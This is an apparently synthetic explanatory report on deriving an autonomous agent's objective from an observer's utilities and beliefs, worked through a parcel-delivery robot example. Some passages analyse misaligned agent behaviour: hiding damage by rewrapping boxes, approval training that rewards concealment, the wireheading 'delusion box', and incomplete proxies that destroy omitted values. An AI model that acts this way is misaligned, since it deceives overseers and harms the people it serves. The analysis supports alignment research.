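# Setting an autonomous agent's objective from an observer's beliefs about outcomes

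## The agent, the observer and what each can see

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions based on sensor readings or other inputs. Someone has to decide what it should pursue. The standard method in decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, is to assign a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and have the agent choose the action with the highest utility on average.

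Setting an agent's objective is harder when the person who supplies the utilities, here called the observer, can see little of how the agent works. She watches a delivery robot come and go, or reads what a software assistant sends back, and she has opinions about how such tasks usually turn out. She can't see the agent's sensor readings, the probabilities it computes with, or the steps from those to an action. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treats this as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates to another whose aims may differ from their own. The added complication is that a human user and an artifact with a limited set of inputs and actions don't frame the problem in the same terms.

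Researchers call it a value alignment problem when the objective specified for an AI system doesn't match what its users want. Much of their work attributes the mismatch to the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour, because it is an unintuitive way to express what someone wants. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) point to another cause. Users specify an objective based on what they expect the agent to do, so if that expectation is wrong, the objective may be wrong too. The observer's beliefs can therefore shape the objective even when nobody has asked her about them.

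### The agent's side

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body convert stimuli into percepts, the controller receives the percepts and sends back commands, and actuators convert the commands into actions. A robot might steer or move an arm, while a program that works only with information might post to a website. Some actions bypass the controller, such as stopping a robot with its stop button, but the ones that matter here go through it. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action for each percept or for each history of percepts.

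The law article *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with a definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. For each possible sequence of percepts, a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. This definition takes the performance measure as given. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Russell and Norvig first described the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful, then acknowledged that this leaves the problem of "deciding how and when to evaluate the agent's success". The observer has to solve that problem with the information available to her.

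The agent does not see everything either. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes an agent that must act on a signal without access to the state of the world that produced it. Simeone calls the signal an observation, but this report calls it a percept and keeps "observation" for what the human observer sees. How well an action turns out depends on the state, so the agent needs probabilities for the states given its percept. Those probabilities are the beliefs of an agent of this kind.

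Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, finds the vocabulary of beliefs and goals increasingly useful for describing and predicting what AI agents do, while granting that unease about it is justified for calculators and compilers. Levine uses a delivery drone to show why both words are needed. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with the pizza goal, it is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw the pizza land on the road could not tell whether the drone's goal or its map was at fault.

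### The observer's side

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that looks something up online before it answers. The user never sees the pages it retrieved, but she can click thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer may train on her rating. Her observation is the reply on her screen, and her belief is a set of probabilities for what may have happened to produce it.

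Anyone who deals with an autonomous system is normally in a similar position. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), which presents a mathematical model of agents that take one another into account when planning, explicitly assumes that an agent's observations, beliefs and preferences are private and that other agents cannot observe them directly. The paper treats this privacy as one aspect of autonomy.

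An observer can sometimes understand a simple controller by inspecting its internal process. Levine reports that even the engineers who design current AI systems often cannot follow the internal process except by reading the text a model produces while it reasons, and that newer models are increasingly able to reason without producing any text. An ordinary user is in a worse position than the engineers.

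The observer is left with the agent's behaviour, which can mislead. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, by Shapiro and Gervasio, describes an experiment on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. The experimenters kept its driving program fixed and changed only the reward function. The "airport driver" lost reward for departing from its target speed. The "goldfish driver", which had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, lost reward for every manoeuvre. After learning, both followed the car in front at similarly short distances. The goldfish driver's distance was the shortest of all, because a driver who resists changing speed tends to creep up on the car ahead. A person who saw only the gap between the cars would have concluded that both drivers were in a hurry. To tell them apart, she would have had to watch something else, such as how often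 each cut in front of a faster vehicle, which the goldfish driver did least.

### Expected utility, and a robot that carries parcels

A small example can illustrate the arithmetic. A robot carries a parcel either fast, so that it arrives on time, or carefully, so that it arrives late. The observer sees the arrival time and the outside of the box. Only the robot has a shock reading, either high or low, which it has when it chooses its speed. Neither of them sees the contents, and a box can look undamaged when the vase inside is broken.

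The observer assigns utilities to three outcomes: 1 to an intact parcel that arrives on time, 0.8 to an intact parcel that arrives late, and 0 to a broken parcel. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all three numbers by a hundred would not change her preferences. She believes a fast parcel is broken with probability 0.05 and a careful one with probability 0.02.

The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. With *a* for the action, *o* for an outcome, P for probability and *u* for utility:

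EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The vertical bar means "given". For the observer this comes to:

| Behaviour | Intact, on time (utility 1) | Intact, late (utility 0.8) | Broken (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Careful | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.784 |

She prefers fast by a fair margin. She accepts a somewhat higher risk of breakage because lateness makes every surviving parcel worth a fifth less to her.

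An agent that acts on a percept *x* uses the same formula with one change. The probability of each outcome now depends on the percept as well as the action:

EU(*a* | *x*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Simeone shows that the agent can then maximize its overall expected utility by choosing, for each percept separately, an action with the highest expected utility given that percept, and that choosing at random never improves on this. Once the agent has the right probabilities for the hidden state given the percept, it can discard the percept, because nothing else in it is relevant to the choice.

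Simeone also considers an agent that, instead of averaging, judges each action by the utility it can secure with some high probability and ignores the remaining cases. If the robot had to secure its result with probability 0.9, fast would still win, because it delivers utility 1 in 95 cases out of 100, while careful can never do better than 0.8. If the required probability were 0.97, careful would win, because it would still secure 0.8, while fast could not secure anything above 0. The argument for averaging is that if the utilities are set by the observer's choices between gambles, they already include her attitude to risk, and a more cautious decision rule would count it twice.

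Utilities and probabilities play different roles in these sums, so it helps to use a notation that keeps them separate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) borrows one from the statistician Leonard Savage. An act maps each state of the world to a consequence, and a utility function maps each consequence to a number. In the parcel case, the relevant part of the state is whether the contents, as packed, would survive a fast trip and whether they would survive a careful one. "Fast" maps every state in which they would survive a fast trip to the consequence "intact and on time", and every other state to "broken". The observer's 0.95 is her probability for the states in which the contents would survive a fast trip, and her 1 is the utility she assigns to "intact and on time".

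Herrmann and colleagues let the agent's probabilities vary from state to state too, so a person who is unsure about the world is also unsure what the agent believes. This fits the robot well, because the observer does not know whether the robot's reading is high or low. She therefore cannot know what chance of breakage it would compute, even if she knew exactly how it turned readings into probabilities.

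### Utility, approval and the agent's objective

People use the word "value" for at least three things in this setting.

The observer's utility attaches to an outcome. A broken parcel has utility 0 for her whether or not she ever learns that it broke.

The observer judges behaviour by how it looks to her. Suppose the robot arrives on time with a clean box, but the vase inside is smashed. She is pleased and would rate the delivery well, although the outcome is the worst on her list. In the model of Lang and colleagues, a person comparing two pieces of behaviour judges each by its average value over everything that might have happened, given what she saw. Her judgement therefore depends partly on her beliefs. They mention an early case in which human evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. There may have been nothing wrong with what those evaluators wanted.

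An observer can also disapprove of an agent that shares her utilities. The essay *Policy Alignment* argues that an agent which learned a person's utility function and optimised it would still not be perfectly aligned with her, and sketches an alternative based on the policy instead. For example, if the parcel robot has the observer's exact utilities and a high shock reading, it may slow down. She sees a late parcel where she wanted a fast one and objects, even though she and the robot agree on what a late parcel is worth.

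The agent's objective is whatever quantity its controller actually computes with. The forum post *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* calls this an "operational" utility function, a specific program that may run as code, and distinguishes it from a "prescriptive" one, which a different observer has estimated and extrapolated. The two can differ. Learning can also create a gap between the specified objective and the agent's own. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* points out that training selects a policy for its performance on a reward signal, and that the resulting policy may have goals only indirectly linked to that reward. Specifying the right quantity therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will compute with it.

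An engineer who can set the objective directly still has to write it in terms the agent can evaluate. The parcel robot can perceive a shock reading but not whether a parcel is broken. It also chooses its speed, so its objective needs a value for each of four combinations of reading and speed: high and fast, high and careful, low and fast, and low and careful. Shapiro and Gervasio propose setting the agent's reward for a situation, as the agent perceives it, equal to the human's expected utility for the corresponding situation, as the human would describe it. But the observer has supplied only two expected utilities, 0.95 and 0.784, one for each speed. If the engineer uses these same two values for both readings, the robot will go fast regardless of the shock reading.

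The same shortfall appears when we count policies. With two readings and two speeds, the robot could follow four fixed rules: always fast, always careful, careful only when the reading is high, or careful only when it is low. The observer's ranking compares only "always fast" with "always careful", so it doesn't cover the rule most people would think of first, which is to slow down when the reading is high.

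### Three gaps in the example

Nothing so far justifies the value of 0.8 for a late, intact parcel, and the ranking depends on it. If the observer had chosen 0.97 instead, careful would have scored about 0.951, slightly more than fast. She needs a way of choosing this value that makes 0.8 a better answer than 0.97 and justifies multiplying the value by a probability.

The observer cares about whether the contents are "broken", but the sensor measures shock. She has never seen a high shock reading, so she has no view on what one means. Before her utilities can guide the robot, somebody has to specify how probable each of her outcomes is for each reading and speed.

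The observer's estimate of 0.05 may also be wrong, since she sees the boxes only from the outside and so has little evidence about breakage. A small error would not change the choice, because with her other numbers held fixed, fast remains the better option until the chance of breaking a fast parcel passes 0.216. But a robot with a high reading might have good grounds for a probability above 0.216, and it would then have to act on either her probability or its own.

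## What counts as an outcome

The observer assigns her utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 to categories of outcomes, each a set of outcomes that she treats as equivalent. Someone has to define these categories before she can assign the utilities, and how they are defined can change what the robot does.

Every delivery has to fall into exactly one category. Suppose she had listed "intact and on time", "late" and "broken". A parcel handled carefully is certain to be late and has a 0.02 chance of being broken, so the probabilities would add up to 1.02, because a parcel that was both late and broken would be counted twice.

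Gaps in the list cause a different problem. If the robot sometimes loses a parcel and no category covers this, the formula skips the case, which has the same effect as giving it utility 0. On her scale, a broken parcel also has utility 0. But that zero was arbitrary, and if she had put "broken" at 10 and "intact and on time" at 11, the same omission would have made a lost parcel far worse than a broken one. Savage thought adding "something else" could always complete a list of possibilities, though he admitted that some probabilities involving it would be vague. The catch-all also needs a utility, which is hard for her to choose for something she can't describe.

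The categories must also be fine enough that nothing the observer cares about varies within one. "Broken" can cover both early and late deliveries if she doesn't care what time a broken parcel arrives, but it is too coarse if some parcels contain a cheap mug and others an heirloom.

### Merging two categories

Suppose an engineer shortens the list by merging the two intact categories and gives the merged category a utility of 0.9, halfway between their separate utilities of 1 and 0.8.

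| Behaviour | Probability of "intact" | Expected utility, merged | Expected utility, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.784 |

The robot now goes carefully, although the observer prefers fast. Replacing 0.9 with another positive utility wouldn't help, because any positive *v* gives 0.95*v* for fast and 0.98*v* for careful. With lateness gone from the list, the speeds differ only in how often the robot breaks things.

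Expected utility theory permits coarse categories as long as the utility of each category equals the average utility of the outcomes inside it, weighted by how probable each outcome is under the action in question. Every intact fast parcel is on time and every intact careful one is late, so "intact" is worth 1 after a fast trip and 0.8 after a careful one. Those values restore the original ranking, but the category no longer has a single utility. The engineer's 0.9 would be about right only for a robot that chose its speed by tossing a coin, since its intact parcels would be worth 0.898 on average. Merging two outcomes is therefore safe if she values them equally, or if they occur in the same proportions whatever the robot does.

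This condition works because expected utility is an average. Some decision theorists prefer risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, tested this rule on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people favor certainty in a way that ordinary expected utility can't reproduce. When they described the outcomes in more detail, in one natural way, the rule came out risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. An observer who adopted such a rule would have to worry about category boundaries even where they are harmless under ordinary expected utility.

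### Small worlds and grand worlds

In Savage's framework of acts, states and consequences, the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. To derive utilities, Savage also needed a constant act for every consequence, an act that produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that this requires people to evaluate impossible acts. They use Savage's own example of a man deciding whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to an omelet made with five good ones. The assumption requires him to rank his real options alongside an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

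The parcel example has the same difficulty. If the contents would not survive a fast trip, the robot cannot deliver them intact and on time, but the assumption requires an act that does so. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if the theory assigns utilities only to consequences that can occur and compares only acts with finitely many consequences. These restrictions matter little for a parcel robot.

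Their objection also shows a drawback of fine categories. "Intact and on time after a fast trip over cobbles" can occur in very few states, while "intact" can occur in many, so the finer outcome is harder to use in the comparisons that fix utilities. More detail protects the observer from the engineer's mistake of merging outcomes, but it makes each outcome harder to evaluate separately from its circumstances.

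Savage did not expect anyone to describe consequences completely. A complete description of a delivery would include whether the recipient liked the vase and what became of it. He called a description that omits nothing relevant a grand world, and a manageable simplification of it a small world. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"*, quote him as saying that one gets from the larger world to the smaller "by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright". By this standard, an engineer may treat cracked and shattered vases alike, but may not leave out the possibility that the parcel is lost.

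A consequence in the small world is therefore still a gamble in the grand one. The vase that arrives intact and on time may delight the recipient or get knocked off a shelf the next day, and the observer's utility of 1 has to be an average over these possibilities. The average is sound as long as the robot's speed doesn't affect these later events. If fast trips also wake the neighbours, her three categories are too coarse, for the same reason the engineer's two were.

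Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, according to Binmore (2017) in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. *Making decisions in large worlds* distinguishes small worlds from large ones with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Someone who sets an autonomous agent's objective has to look ahead for every trip it will make, so she is more likely than most decision-makers to be in a large world.

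Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and argues that people construct small worlds. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a decision with a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be poor. If so, the observer has to defend her list of three outcomes, and being satisfied with the resulting ranking isn't enough.

Savage built all of a person's small worlds by grouping the states of a single larger space. Gyntelberg and Hansen question whether all small worlds fit into one such space. They drop this requirement, keep ordinary probabilities within each small world, and add axioms that make an event's probability the same in any two small worlds that share it. The observer divides deliveries by punctuality and damage, and the robot divides them by shock readings. Any method of connecting these descriptions has to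 assume that both fit into one larger world.

### Which differences make a different outcome

Almost any two deliveries differ somehow, so the observer needs a rule for which differences count. John Broome posed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, one of the two basic axioms of preference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

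Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a circle. But anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency this way, and then transitivity rules out no preferences. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, though the day of the week normally wouldn't be.

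This rule presupposes a standard for which preferences are rational, but many decision theorists think no such standard exists beyond consistency. An engineer working for the observer could follow a looser rule and split a category wherever the observer has a preference. If she minds a parcel being late because the robot stalled, but not because the robot waited for a child to cross, these become two outcomes. The looser rule fits her preferences, but it makes her mistakes harder to catch. An inconsistent answer could mean that a category is missing or that she made a slip, and she would have to say which.

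### What the observer sees and what is so

"The box looks fine" and "the contents are intact" are both possible outcome categories, but the observer can check only the box. Suppose the robot can rewrap damaged boxes. If the observer assigns utilities to how the box looks, a fast trip with rewrapping scores 1, because every box arrives on time and looks fine. If she assigns them to the state of the contents, the same trip scores 0.95, the same as it would without rewrapping.

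In a closely related problem, an agent alters its own input. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which an agent may have access to a "delusion box", a device that replaces the percepts sent by the environment with others of the agent's choosing. Suppose the agent maximises a reward contained in its percepts. With the box it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, while without the box it earns a lower average *r*. If *p* is its probability that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). Trying the box is therefore the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that earns 0.95 without the box, this threshold is about 0.952, so even a successful agent will try the box once it is confident that the box exists.

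Hibbard's solution is to compute utility from the states of the agent's model of its environment, which the agent infers from its history of percepts and actions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he motivates this by introspection, saying that he values things according to his mental model of the world, even though he built that model from observations. A film also gives him vivid observations, but they update his model of a make-believe world, which motivates him quite differently.

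A robot of this kind would use its shock reading as evidence about the vase. If it considered tampering with the sensor, its current model would predict a low reading but no change in the vase, so tampering would add no utility. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal version, in which an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on any device that distorts its percepts. The paper notes that Hibbard considers his own utility functions different in spirit from these, so the formal result may not fully capture his idea.

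The argument also applies to the observer's input if her utilities are fixed and concern the box's contents. The robot then has no more reason to rewrap a box than to tamper with its own sensor. This requires the robot's model to represent whether the contents are intact, which a model built from shock readings may not do.

The extension fails if the agent keeps learning its utility function from the observer. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an agent that deludes itself to satisfy a given utility function from one that shifts the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's proposal deals with the first kind of agent. But if the robot treats the observer's reactions as evidence of what she values, rewrapping a box changes that evidence, and training on her approval can reward the robot for hiding damage.

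If the parcel is a present, she may also care how the box looks for its own sake. The outcome should then include the box's appearance as well as the condition of the contents, and rewrapping a dented box actually helps her. The engineer has to ask whether she wants a clean box or only takes one as a sign that the vase survived.

### Finding the categories by asking

People often can't list their categories in advance. The observer may say that she wants parcels to arrive "in good condition" but be unable to define it. Craig Boutilier, Kevin Regan and Paolo Viappiani studied this situation in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (2009). Their user might want a "safe" car, and the system has a catalogue of objective attributes but must learn which combination she calls safe. It asks her whether particular cars count as safe, and it keeps every definition that fits her answers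 so far.

The system doesn't need to learn the whole definition. For each product, it computes the maximum regret, which is the most utility the user could lose, under any definition still possible, by accepting that product instead of the best one. It recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret and can stop asking questions once that number is low enough. In a later paper, the three researchers elicited the features and their utilities together.

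The same arithmetic applies to the robot's two speeds. Suppose "good condition" can mean either unbroken contents or unbroken contents in a box with no dents. Suppose also that fast trips dent a quarter of the boxes whose contents survive, that careful trips dent none, and that any parcel not in good condition has utility 0.

| Definition of "good condition" | Fast | Careful | Regret of fast | Regret of careful |
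|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents unbroken | 0.95 | 0.784 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Contents unbroken, box undented | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.071 | 0 |

Fast has the smaller maximum regret. If the observer can accept a possible loss of 0.071, the engineer can choose fast without asking her anything. Otherwise, the engineer can settle the definition by asking her one question about a dented box with an unbroken vase. The method works only if some combination of catalogued attributes matches what she means. If the catalogue has no entry for the smell of diesel on the wrapping paper, questions about catalogued attributes won't reveal that she minds it.

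### When a new outcome comes to light

An observer may discover an outcome that she had never considered, which is different from having given it probability zero. Dekel and colleagues (1998) explain the difference with contracts. One advantage of a short contract is that the near future is easier to foresee than the distant future. If people gave unforeseen events probability zero, they would see no harm in leaving them out of a contract and no such advantage in a short one. Similarly, an observer who suspects that her list of outcomes is incomplete has a reason to set the robot's objective for a month instead of for good, even though she can't say what is missing.

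Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) for revising probabilities when a person becomes aware of a new consequence. She takes probability from the old possibilities but keeps the ratios among them the same. Her attitudes to gambles over the old consequences don't change either, so she can keep her old utilities.

Suppose the observer learns that a hurrying robot can knock someone down. She gives this a probability of 0.01 on a fast trip and 0 on a careful one, and treats "someone hurt" as a single outcome, whatever happens to the parcel. Her old probabilities for the fast trip were 0.95 for an intact parcel and 0.05 for a broken one. Karni and Vierø's rule preserves their ratio of 19 to 1, so they become 0.9405 and 0.0495. If *w* is the utility of someone getting hurt, on a scale where a broken parcel is 0 and an intact, punctual one is 1, the fast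 trip is now worth 0.9405 + 0.01*w*, against 0.784 for the careful one. The careful trip becomes the better choice once *w* falls below −15.65, and most people would probably put *w* much lower.

The rule doesn't supply the 0.01 or the value of *w*. Keeping the old ratio is also questionable in a case like this. A robot that runs into people probably bumps into door frames too, so the discovery should make her more pessimistic about the vase. Proportional revision is reasonable only when the new possibility carries no information about the relative chances of the old ones.

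Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when the picture held by someone with limited but growing awareness is an adequate small world for a particular decision. An incomplete list of outcomes can still be good enough. Leaving out lost parcels wouldn't affect the choice of speed if both speeds lost them equally often and the observer's probabilities and utilities for the remaining cases stayed the same. Leaving out the injuries does affect it, because only fast trips cause them.

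### Optimising only some of what matters

So far the robot has chosen between two speeds, which limits the damage a bad list can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that can keep changing the world in whatever direction its objective favours.

In this model, the state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and a person's utility rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint function, which also rises with every attribute, determines which states are feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot maximizes it. The model has no probabilities. The person knows her own utility function but can't communicate all of it.

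If the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one were above that bound, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

This alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem identifies when it isn't. Suppose that, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous. A proxy is dangerous if, for any level *u*, however low, and any omitted attribute, fully optimising the proxy brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, provided that the attribute's lower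 bound is low enough. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises. The condition holds, for example, when gains in each attribute become steadily less valuable relative to the resources they use, under some further technical assumptions.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly, so the designer would not have seen the problem in the early results.

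The engineer's merged category shows the same problem on a small scale. Merging the two intact outcomes left punctuality out of the objective, so the robot gave up all of it for a slightly lower chance of breakage. The observer's expected utility fell from 0.95 to 0.784. Omitting breakage would have done no harm, because a robot with only punctuality in its objective would go fast, which the observer prefers anyway. With only two speeds, an incomplete objective can still give the right answer by luck. If the robot could always go faster, pursuing punctuality alone would eventually lead it to break nearly everything.

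Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss, under the further assumptions that utility is smooth and concave and the constraint is smooth and convex. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to build because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has told it about.

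The person could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Revising the proxy doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, so her safest move is to switch it off at once. Revision works better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as its gains on the proxy require. She can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility gained per unit of the constraint used. For small enough changes, improving this proxy also improves her true utility. She has to update the proxy before the robot moves too far, and the guarantee no longer holds once the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy.

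With regular updates to the proxy, the process converges to the best feasible state if the robot leaves omitted attributes unchanged and each new proxy includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

All the interactive results assume that the person sees the full state of the world before each update. The parcel robot's observer doesn't, so if the robot's fast trips began to break more vases inside clean boxes, she would see punctual deliveries and have no reason to change the objective.

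## Asking the observer for utilities and probabilities

In the parcel example, the observer has to supply the 0.8 for an intact parcel that arrives late, and the 0.05 and 0.02 for breakage. Her answers depend on how the engineer asks.

The engineer could ask the observer to rate a late parcel on a scale where a broken one scores 0 and an intact, punctual one scores 100. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call this direct scaling and object that it has no theoretical justification. Even a person who maximises expected utility might report an increasing transformation of her utilities instead of the utilities themselves. An observer whose utility for a late parcel is 0.8 could rate it at 64 (the square) or 89 (the square root), and multiplying either rating by a probability would give the wrong expected utility.

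### Utilities from gambles

The standard gamble avoids this by putting a probability into the question. The engineer offers the observer a choice between a parcel that is certain to arrive intact but late, and a gamble that gives her an intact, punctual parcel with probability *p* and a broken one otherwise. At *p* = 0.99 she takes the gamble, and at *p* = 0.5 she takes the late parcel. The engineer varies *p* until she has no preference, which happens at 0.8. Then:

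*u*(late) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

This is why 0.8 is preferable to 0.97, and why it is multiplied by a probability. A utility on this scale is a chance of the best outcome. A careful trip gives her a 0.98 chance of something she values as much as a 0.8 chance of a parcel arriving intact and on time, so she values the whole trip as much as a 0.784 chance of such a delivery. The calculation assumes that her choices between gambles obey certain axioms, which the next section discusses.

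With the certainty-equivalent method, the engineer fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. This requires outcomes that come in degrees, so he would have to replace "late" with a number of hours. Suppose the observer is indifferent between a parcel that is certain to be six hours late and an even chance of a punctual parcel or a broken one. Six hours late then has utility 0.5. If she is also indifferent between two hours late and an even chance of punctual or six hours late, two hours late has utility 0.75. He can keep halving the utility intervals until he has enough points.

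Wakker and Deneffe proposed a third method, the trade-off method, in which neither option is certain. In their main experiment, participants imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases and having to choose an operation before learning which disease it was. With disease 1, the common operation gave them 5 more years of life and the new operation gave them 2. With disease 2, the common operation gave them 6 years, and participants stated how many years the new operation would have to give for the two operations to be equally good overall. The experimenters then replaced the 6 with each participant's answer and asked again, until each participant had given four answers.

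Let *q* be a participant's probability for disease 2, *x*₀ the initial 6 years, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the first two answers. The two indifferences imply:

*q* × [*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)] = (1 − *q*) × [*u*(5) − *u*(2)]

*q* × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] = (1 − *q*) × [*u*(5) − *u*(2)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step in utility from *x*₀ to *x*₁ equals the step from *x*₁ to *x*₂. Nobody needs to know *q*, as long as it is above zero and stays the same. Four answers divide the range into four equal steps of utility.

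The experimenters then asked the same people certainty-equivalent questions, and gave 20 of them standard gambles, over the range each person had already marked out. They analysed answers from 41 of the 54 participants. If people maximised expected utility, the two columns of years below would match, and the last column would be the same as the first.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Years, trade-off | Years, certainty equivalent | Probability stated in the standard gamble |
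|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

The standard gamble produced by far the largest discrepancy. Of the 20 people who answered it, 14 gave probabilities above the predicted value all three times, and nobody gave probabilities at or below it all three times. The gaps were smaller in a second experiment, about investments. The standard-gamble averages there were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-off results.

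Wakker and Deneffe blame two biases. People overvalue a sure thing relative to a risky one, which distorts both of the older methods. People also give more attention to the scale they answer on, so someone who has to name a probability dwells on the risk, and this affects only the standard gamble. The trade-off method avoids the first bias because it contains no sure option, and the second because people answer in years. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, two leading accounts of how people choose, describe ways that people distort probabilities. The trade-off method also recovers the right utilities for someone who distorts them in these ways, provided the ranking of the outcomes by size stays the same across the questions.

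The experiment alone can't show that the trade-off answers were the accurate ones. Those questions always came first, and each one built on the previous answer, so an early error would have affected all the later answers. The support for the method comes mostly from the algebra. The method also takes more effort, because it needs more questions and people have to compare two gambles at once.

For the parcel robot, the likely bias is harmless. If the observer's 0.8 is inflated, a late parcel is worth less to her than she indicated, and fast leads by a wider margin. If she had answered 0.97, careful would have come out barely ahead, and an inflation much smaller than those in the table would have made it the wrong choice.

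The standard gamble does have a practical advantage here, since it works on a list of three unordered categories, while the other two methods need a graded outcome. An engineer who still wants to use it can check the answer by asking for the same utility in a different way and letting the observer resolve any conflict. When that isn't possible, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, recommend correcting the answers numerically for the usual distortions. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents.

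### Which question is worth asking

The engineer may not need an exact utility. Suppose he knows only that the utility of a late parcel, *v*, lies between 0.7 and 1. Fast is worth 0.95 whatever *v* is, and careful is worth 0.98*v*. They are equal when *v* = 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. He only needs to find out whether the observer's *v* is above or below 0.969. He can do this with one standard gamble, by asking whether she would rather have a late parcel for certain, or a 0.969 chance of a punctual one and a 0.031 chance of a broken one.

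Whether to ask the observer a question depends on how much the answer would improve the decision. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats questioning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of someone who acts repeatedly without seeing the true state. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and the system holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The system can ask the user a question, which carries a penalty and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, or it can make the decision, which ends the process and yields the user's expected utility. Answers may be wrong with a known probability.

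If every value of *v* between 0.7 and 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.85, so careful is worth 0.833 and the robot would go fast without any questions. If the engineer asks the question at 0.969, the observer will choose the late parcel with probability 0.102. In that case *v* averages about 0.985, careful is worth 0.965, and switching to it gains 0.015. The expected gain is therefore 0.102 × 0.015, or about 0.0015. A question at 0.8 gains nothing, because fast stays ahead on average after either answer. The same is true of any question below about 0.939 when it is asked on its own.

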